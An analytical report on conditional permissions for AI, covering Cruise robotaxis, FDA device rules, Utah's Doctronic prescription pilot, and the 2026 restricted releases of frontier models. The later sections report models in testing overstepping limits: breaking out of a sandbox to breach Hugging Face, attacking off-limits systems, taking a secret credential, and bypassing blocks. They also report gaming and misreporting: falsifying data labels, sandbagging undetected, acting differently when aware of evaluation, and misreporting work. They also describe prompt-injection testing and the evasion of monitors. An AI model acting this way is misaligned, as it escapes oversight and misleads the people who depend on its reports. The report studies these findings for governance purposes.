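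Experts over-rely on AI suggestions too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a suggested grade they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists would meet such errors in practice. But it makes requiring an expert to check every result a much less reassuring condition than it sounds.

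Wen and others, cited by Konrad and colleagues, found that training a model on human ratings can make its wrong answers more convincing to evaluators on complex questions and programming tasks. A reviewer who catches an older system's clumsy mistakes may therefore miss those of a newer one.

Reviewers can check an AI's output better when they have another basis for judgement. A doctor who was in the room can compare a note with what the patient said, and a radiologist can grade an image before seeing the AI's suggestion. One criterion in US guidance on decision-support software is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. This is sensible, but a doctor with 90 seconds per case may not review the basis even when they can.

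An employer can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors among ordinary outputs. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their catch rate for errors of that kind is roughly 90%. Frequent agreement between reviewers and the system is much weaker evidence that review works, because it can mean either that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers approve nearly everything. To find out which, the employer should have some reviewers make their own decision before they see the system's.

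### Monitoring, updates and expiry

Checking an output before anyone acts on it can prevent harm, while checking a sample afterwards mainly measures how often harm occurs and can be slow to detect it. Suppose a system issues 500 prescriptions a month, 1 in 200 is seriously wrong, and a doctor checks a random 10% and recognises every error. The doctor has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month and 78% after six months. By then, about 15 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. Checking a larger share of prescriptions for the riskiest drugs would help, but sampling can't replace reviewing every prescription.

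Monitoring also needs to cover errors that nobody reports. A patient whose drug is slightly unsuitable may never complain, and one who falls ill may not connect the illness with the software. An employer can look for these cases by following up with a random sample of users.

An update can make earlier test results obsolete, so a clinic should run the same cases through the old and new versions before switching, which is possible only if the vendor gives notice. If the permission has an expiry date, someone has to review the evidence again even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Expiry dates work less well once a clinic has let go the staff who used to do the work, because ending the permission has become expensive.

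### Automated vehicles in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Each deployment permit limits where and in what conditions the cars may drive. When the DMV gave Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, its first deployment permit in 2021, it restricted the cars to parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour and in no more than light rain or fog.

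Before granting a permit, the state relies mainly on the company's own evidence. The manufacturer certifies that it has tested the vehicles in conditions like those of the intended area and is satisfied that they are safe. It must also show that it can pay for injuries. Proving in advance that deaths would be rare would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so much of the testing has to happen during the early stages.

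In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

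The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV considered the cars unsafe for public use and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

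The limits on area, hours and fleet size did not prevent this accident. They reduced the number of cars on the road, and so the chances of a similar one, but they did not address the fault, which lay in what the car did after a rare kind of collision. Revocation did work, 22 days later, but the DMV depended on the company for the most important evidence, so the company partly controlled a condition that looked independent of it.

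Regulators also learn about vehicles from the reports that companies must file. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of these reports as evidence of how capable the vehicles are. California's disengagement reports recorded test miles and the times when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. The state didn't design them to compare companies. A company that tests on quiet streets will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and driving outside California.

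Federal crash reports have related problems. Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, early information may be unverified, and several reports can describe the same incident. The reports also don't give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A company that reports 30 crashes after driving 10 million miles has half the crash rate of one that reports six after driving 1 million, although its total is five times as high.

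Lin and colleagues consider a comparison stronger when it includes this mileage. They cite a study by Kusano and others that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with estimates for human drivers. The result depends on how well those estimates match Waymo's roads and conditions, and on data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still include companies in such studies, because much of the data is available only from them. They ask for clear definitions, open methods and independent replication where possible.

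The paper argues about what data can show and doesn't estimate how often anyone has been misled. Its argument is persuasive and applies well beyond cars. For example, a hospital that has received no complaints about its AI scribe has learned something about its complaints procedure, but not much about the scribe's error rate. California has since expanded its reporting rules, which should give regulators more information but will make comparisons with earlier years harder.

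### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits a device for a stated intended use, which covers what the device does and for which patients. A company that wants to sell it for a different use generally needs a new authorisation. For most AI devices, the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Companies therefore often submit a comparison with an earlier product rather than a trial showing that patients do better.

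The intended-use statement restricts the company more than the doctor. American doctors may generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they judge it appropriate. A hospital that wants staff to keep to the tested use has to enforce that limit itself, for example by allowing only certain departments to open the software.

Since the end of 2022, the law has let companies applying to the FDA include a predetermined change control plan for updates to their devices. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks and benefits the changes could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

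A company might plan to retrain its retinal software on photographs from a new camera. It would commit in advance to releasing the new version only if that version still found a stated share of cases in a fixed set of images. This is much better than testing an update only after a problem appears, and much faster than applying again for every change. The condition can still fail if the images leave out a group of patients for whom the new version is worse, because the update would pass the test and nobody would have a reason to look further.

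The regime is weakest at gathering evidence after permission is granted. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and others of 692 FDA-approved AI devices. The documents for only 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a plan to follow the device's performance in use.

Manufacturers of the other 630 devices still have to report certain serious incidents, and hospitals may run checks that never appear in FDA documents. But an incident gets reported only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the device. If software misses a cancer, the patient may not find out for years, and may never learn that software read the scan. A planned study could find such errors by comparing the software's results with later diagnoses.

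### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and allowed AI to do work that the law reserves for clinicians. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The first pilot involves the company Doctronic. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the company's software renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a drug outside an approved list. The list has 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*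 (2026). Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The software then checks a prescription database and asks about side effects and other medicines.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care cases. Its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of them, but its first choice of diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also didn't test prescription renewal, where the patient may feel fine and the system has to notice that a drug has become unsuitable, whereas an urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint. The 99.2% figure was therefore weak evidence for using the system to renew prescriptions, and the state was relying heavily on the conditions it attached.

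The main condition is that review decreases in stages. The table compares the number of patients in each stage for Doctronic, Nolla Health and Legion. Doctronic's numbers come from Healthesystems. Those for Nolla Health, whose app has prescribed acne treatments since October 2026, come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Clinician reviews before dispatch | Clinician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
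|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random samples |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% required | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla, eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly |

Published accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 reviews for each class of medication, not 250 in total. If the total were 250, there would be little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs, so even a perfect record would provide almost no evidence about most of them.

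### What Utah has learned so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests.

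| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

If the software had acted alone, it would have issued all 720 renewals, including the 22 that neither doctor approved on the information available. Those 22 renewals would not necessarily have injured anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis had rated the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

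The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had declined to approve, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A stricter check would also send the second doctor some cases that the first had approved. Even 97% is below Legion's 98% target, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

The State of Utah has said that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but an agreement rate can hide rare, serious errors. If two competent doctors often disagree over whether to ask for more information, a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 cases will barely change the rate. The state would have to count serious errors separately. The doctors who produced the figures work for Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next stage. A doctor who sees the software's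 recommendation first may also go along with it. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could address both problems.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but the 91% figure would describe the older version. The added renewals would also be ones the older version was not confident enough to approve, so they need more checking than the rest.

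The pilot hasn't yet shown whether patients benefit. The state planned to measure most benefits in later stages, once it had established safety. At the time of its status report, it had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office thought that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard limits would stop the software from dispensing controlled substances.

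### The dispute over suspension

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. It added that patients still had to see a doctor at regular intervals, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

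The reply addresses the immediate safety concern fairly well, provided the doctors review carefully. It is less convincing about the later stages, when most renewals would go out before a doctor had seen them. The board's objection also concerns something an agreement rate can't measure. Doctors sometimes notice an unrelated problem during a renewal visit, and software that correctly renews a blood pressure drug may still remove that opportunity.

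The state later removed at least one drug from the pilot's list, tightened requirements for continuity of care and set up a working group with the board. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), in October 2026, about a year after the parties signed the agreement, a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

### Verification Coverage

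Konrad and colleagues' rule that one missing safeguard blocks permission has a formal version, which they call Verification Coverage. A deployment scores 1 for each of the six safeguards that is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 for each that isn't:

Verification Coverage = minimum of the six scores

A deployment with five safeguards out of six would average 0.83, but its Verification Coverage would be 0. Konrad and colleagues also allow evaluators to publish a weighted average, but only beside the six separate scores. If the result is 1, an institution may consider the deployment but does not have to approve it.

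The next table sets out what each safeguard requires and how Doctronic's pilot compares. The comparison is not part of their paper.

| Safeguard | What Konrad and colleagues look for | Doctronic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Share of real requests inside the permitted scope | Fixed drug list; renewals only |
| Independent checks | A check on each output, and evidence that the checks work | Company doctors review every renewal; outside evaluation under way |
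| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for finding failures and decline | Monthly reports; random samples planned |
| Accountability | An identifiable responsible party | Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance |
| Appeal | A documented route, with response times and outcomes | Patients can request a doctor's review or complain to the state |
| Revocation | Thresholds, a named decision-maker and a time to act | The state can cancel at any time, for any reason |

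The pilot has an entry in every row, but some are weaker than they look. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports health law scholar Michelle Mello's concern that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state later listed clearer terms on liability among its improvements. The agreement also protects a clinician from discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the prescription might reasonably assume that the doctor had considered it.

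One weakness of scoring each safeguard as present or absent is that a company can score 1 for a documented review procedure that its reviewers don't follow. Konrad and colleagues partly address this by suggesting measures of performance, such as how accurate evaluators remain as a model's abilities approach their own. An institution that adopts the scheme should insist on those measures, because documents alone can't show that a safeguard works.

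The rule is also very strict. Konrad and colleagues rate five existing regimes as high, medium or low on each safeguard, and each has at least one low rating. Medicine and credit are low on monitoring, employment on revocation, automated vehicles on appeal, and criminal justice on four of the six. They say that lacking a surveillance plan would directly block authorisation. This would exclude the 91% of the 692 devices in the FDA review that have no prospective study in their documents, including some that probably help patients.

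Withdrawing all those devices at once would be a mistake. The rule is more reasonable for new permissions in high-stakes work, where a company can design the monitoring before anyone depends on the product. For existing devices, the lowest score is still useful because it shows what to repair first. Medicine would gain more from monitoring devices after approval than from adding another test before it.

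### Do conditions wear away?

The main objection to conditional permission is that it lets in systems that couldn't pass on their own, and that the conditions then weaken. The first part applies to Doctronic's pilot. The state admitted the software on evidence from a different task because doctors would check every renewal. This is defensible because the checks protect patients while producing evidence about renewals. But the case for permission then rested mostly on the doctors, and the state had much less evidence about how well they would catch errors than about the software.

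Anyone granting a permission can usefully ask whether they would still grant it if the condition failed. For example, weak supervision is a minor problem if an employer would use the system unsupervised. Otherwise, the employer should test the supervision as carefully as the system.

There is also some evidence that conditions loosen over time. In about two years, Cruise went from night-time service in parts of San Francisco to permission for paid rides across the city at any hour. Utah went from allowing renewals to allowing first-time prescriptions in less than a year. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new clinical pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026, while Doctronic was still in its first stage. One of them, Nolla's, requires advance review for only 100 patients, although its acne creams carry much less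 risk than most drugs on Doctronic's list.

Staged permissions are meant to loosen as evidence accumulates, however, so an expansion doesn't always mean that the conditions have eroded. Regulators in California and Utah also tightened permissions. California cut Cruise's fleet and then suspended its permits. Utah kept Doctronic under full review and started the outside evaluation that Mello had noted was missing. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the review of its prescriptions.

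This record is too short to show that conditions usually work. It covers a few closely watched programmes and omits failures that nobody noticed. Nobody has compared similar systems with and without a given condition. The cases suggest that limits built into software are more dependable than conditions that require people to stay alert, though these limits do nothing about errors inside the permitted area.

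Oversight can also erode because nobody acts. If full review ends automatically after a set number of patients, a busy regulator can let it lapse without looking at the results. Two of Utah's new pilots avoid this. August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

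## How have restricted releases of frontier AI models been decided?

Utah's regulators agreed on conditions with Doctronic before its software renewed any prescriptions. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set their own conditions and judge whether they have met them. In 2026, they restricted or withheld several models, and the US government intervened in two cases.

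### From a test result to a release decision

A developer's safety framework names the dangerous abilities the developer tests for and the precautions it must take if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and work out how to exploit them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

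A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards, but OpenAI may still release the model once it believes that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company therefore has to judge both how dangerous the model is and how good the safeguards are, and the rules give no number for either judgment.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been trained on some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it also found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

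This is a narrow basis for a claim about "many" systems. But OpenAI was generalising cautiously, and it's hard to see how a model could break into several well-protected targets without a fairly general ability to do so. If the rating was too high, the harm was some delay and some unnecessary refusals.

### Why failing a hazard test proves less than succeeding

A model is very unlikely to find and exploit an unknown flaw by luck, so one success on a fair hazard test is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have allowed too little time, supplied poor tools or written bad instructions, or the model may have held back.

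In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. A weak test draws it out of 40% of them, and harmless models never succeed. Any model that succeeds is therefore dangerous. But 300 dangerous models fail alongside the 500 harmless ones, so a model that fails still has a 37.5% chance of being dangerous. If better testers could draw the ability out of 95% of the models that have it, only 25 dangerous models would fail, and the chance would drop to about 5%. A developer who wants to rely on a model's failure on a hazard test therefore needs evidence about the test, such as whether it detects the ability in models already known to have it.

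The results of biology tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, varied with the tester. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the results in its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. On OpenAI's tests, the model was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at one level of difficulty and slightly better at a higher one. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought that little had changed. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and did less than its best. That is speculation, and the results could also differ because the evaluators asked different questions.

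It can also be hard to tell when a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when asked to underperform, could do so in ways that monitors built to catch this did not detect. This doesn't show that Astra ever did so without being asked.

Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry, because one successful attack proves a weakness, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker gave up too soon. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an agent would read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made it look almost perfect.

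### Two interventions in June

The US government became involved because a developer warned about its own model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws in ways that malicious hackers could exploit, and it limited access to the first version, Claude Mythos Preview. The Associated Press (2026) reports that officials became increasingly concerned after the warning.

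A restriction on who may use a model amounts to a refusal to allow its release if the company can't enforce the restriction selectively. In June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the public. Within days it took both offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

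Later that month, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a "small group of trusted partners" that the administration had approved. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined Sol with other tools. It expected to make the model more widely available within weeks, and objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default".

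Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order under which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary, and the Associated Press noted that officials had not fully developed the procedure. The government was therefore restricting models before it had settled which test results would justify imposing or lifting a restriction, so a developer whose model was restricted couldn't tell what it would have to show to get the model released.

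OpenAI had a fair complaint, since the government restricted Sol even though the model had not crossed OpenAI's threshold. The government's caution now looks more reasonable than it did at the time. In a test that OpenAI built later that summer, Sol attacked off-limits computer systems in more than half of the runs with its usual safeguards switched off. This doesn't vindicate the decision, because the test showed what Sol did on its own, while the government was worried about what hackers might do with such models.

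### OpenAI's conduct tests for GPT-6 Astra

During the summer, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development. It also wrote new conduct tests, several after Astra had finished training, so that Astra could not have been trained on them.

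| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a monitoring model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted off-limits systems during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
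| Drew a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first four are narrow tests, since each covers one kind of temptation in one kind of setting. OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero for attacks on planted systems "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". It expanded its discussion of such limits six days after the launch. *Path to Astra* gives the figure for Sol as 56%, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, perhaps because the documents counted slightly different things.

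The last row comes from a much broader test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, replayed each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new ending. Another model then checked the endings for misconduct and raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra's rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 serious flags in a million tasks. The tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, so the rate could be quite different in a law firm or a hospital.

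Results from an outside evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), were more worrying. AISI put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks.

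OpenAI's test with planted systems ranked the two models in the opposite order, although both tests measured whether a model would go beyond its target when a security task was too hard. Someone who had read only one of these results could easily have trusted the wrong model. AISI warns that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

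Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra reasoned that it was being evaluated in between 41% and 51% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

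OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden security help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring software that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

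The monitoring is a weaker condition than it sounds, because Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) answers that the company relies mainly on the model behaving well and treats monitoring as a second layer. Those priorities are sensible, but they make the release depend heavily on the conduct tests, including those that Apollo's finding calls into question.

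### How GPT-6.1 Astra fell short

On 28 September, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

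Press reports based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account add some detail. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to describe accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training its most powerful models, announced a few days earlier, though people have sometimes confused the two. The pause followed an incident in which a model with no permitted internet access got answers from an outside chatbot. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, that model was not the one whose release was cancelled.

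Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

To see how the trade-off could arise, suppose a model meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. In 90 of them the obstacle is a technical fault that the user would be happy for it to work around, and in the other ten it is a real prohibition. A model that always persists would finish the 90 tasks but break ten rules, while one that always stops would break no rules but leave the 90 tasks unfinished. Training a model to persist could therefore improve its laziness score while worsening its conduct, and an average of the two scores might not change. Asking the user every time would avoid both problems but cause 100 interruptions, and OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra for long, difficult work with little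 human involvement.

### Were those tests narrow?

OpenAI gave no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra in its public statements, so outsiders can judge the tests only indirectly. The day after the announcement, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorisation.

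The tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra are probably the best guide. Some were very narrow, such as one that took away the model's search tool and checked whether its final answer admitted this. Many were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI says it doesn't expect the rates from its test for misleading reports in coding to match those in ordinary use. If GPT-6.1 Astra had failed only one test like these, withholding it would look like an overreaction. But the reported faults involved permission, tool use and honesty about results, which suggests that the model failed in several settings.

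The tests were also probably closer to the model's real job than most skill tests are. An agent that works alone for hours has to respect limits and report accurately whatever its task, so these are core parts of its job, as recording drug names correctly is for an AI scribe. An artificial scenario can still reveal a relevant fault, although it is little help in estimating how often that fault would appear in real use.

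Without a rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell a well-founded refusal from an excessive one. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### Why OpenAI didn't restrict it instead

OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, so it could presumably have done the same with GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain explained how the model fell short but not why OpenAI withheld it altogether, though there are some plausible reasons.

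Restricting advanced security features to trusted testers makes sense when the danger is misuse, because those testers are unlikely to attack anyone. It helps much less when the danger is that the model will exceed its instructions, which can happen even with the most trustworthy user. Human supervision, the usual fallback, is harder when the model's account of its work is unreliable, because the supervisor then has to read the logs, which might take longer than doing the task.

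OpenAI could have given the model stricter instructions. It had tested a policy on when models should stop and get the user's approval, for example before buying something. In simulated office work, the policy cut harmful outcomes by more than half for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which already had far fewer. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for GPT-6.1 Astra.

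As with the Replit assistant that deleted a database, a technical limit would have been more dependable than another instruction. Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to copies of files, with no access to outside accounts, would have protected users from most of the damage, but it would also have made the model much less useful for finishing complicated work alone, which it was built to do.

Withholding the new version also did little harm to customers, who already had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the new version's improvements. A clinic that turns down its only AI scribe, by contrast, goes back to typing notes. OpenAI may also have had motives unrelated to the test results. It faced a lawsuit from Florida and a parliamentary hearing in Australia over its models' behaviour, and another incident would have done it further harm. These reasons don't rule out a small supervised trial, which could have measured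 how often the faults occurred in real work.

The refusal covered only one model in its generation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) mentions the prices of a third, GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What OpenAI released in November

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding its predecessor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders with a High rating for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to help build better AI.

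In passages from the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So OpenAI released a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

The two decisions may still be consistent. Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than claiming to have done something one hasn't, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than the new model. But OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, so readers can't tell whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. They could have told if OpenAI had published a pass mark in advance.

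OpenAI seems to have chosen more caution about scope. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. This would be a sensible compromise between persistence and restraint, although the guide is not evidence that the model follows such instructions.

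OpenAI also tightened one restriction: it planned to offer the version with fewer security refusals only to a smaller group, separately approved for a programme called Daybreak Red. Thezvi was less impressed by the self-improvement safeguards, writing, "I do not expect they would be enough if it mattered most."

### Who decided, and on what evidence

On 30 September, Google made a choice similar to OpenAI's. It said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and restrict who could use it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The table compares the main decisions.

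| Model | Who decided | Concern | Access after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by directive | Possible use in cyberattacks | None; Anthropic took them offline |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Possible use in cyberattacks | A small group of approved partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Critical cyber rating | Paying users; advanced security work for a few testers |
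| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Exceeding its scope and misreporting its work | No public release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Safety | Restricted; not open to the public |

No outside evaluators appear in the second column. AISI and Apollo both contributed findings to GPT-6 Astra's system card, but neither could stop the release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unfavourable ones. Apollo's three days of testing look short compared with the 30 days that the executive order would allow the government.

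OpenAI published long accounts of the tests behind GPT-6 Astra, which it released, but only a few sentences about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld. System cards accompany releases, so outsiders learn least about the failures serious enough to stop a launch. Those are the failures that other developers and regulators would most like to study.

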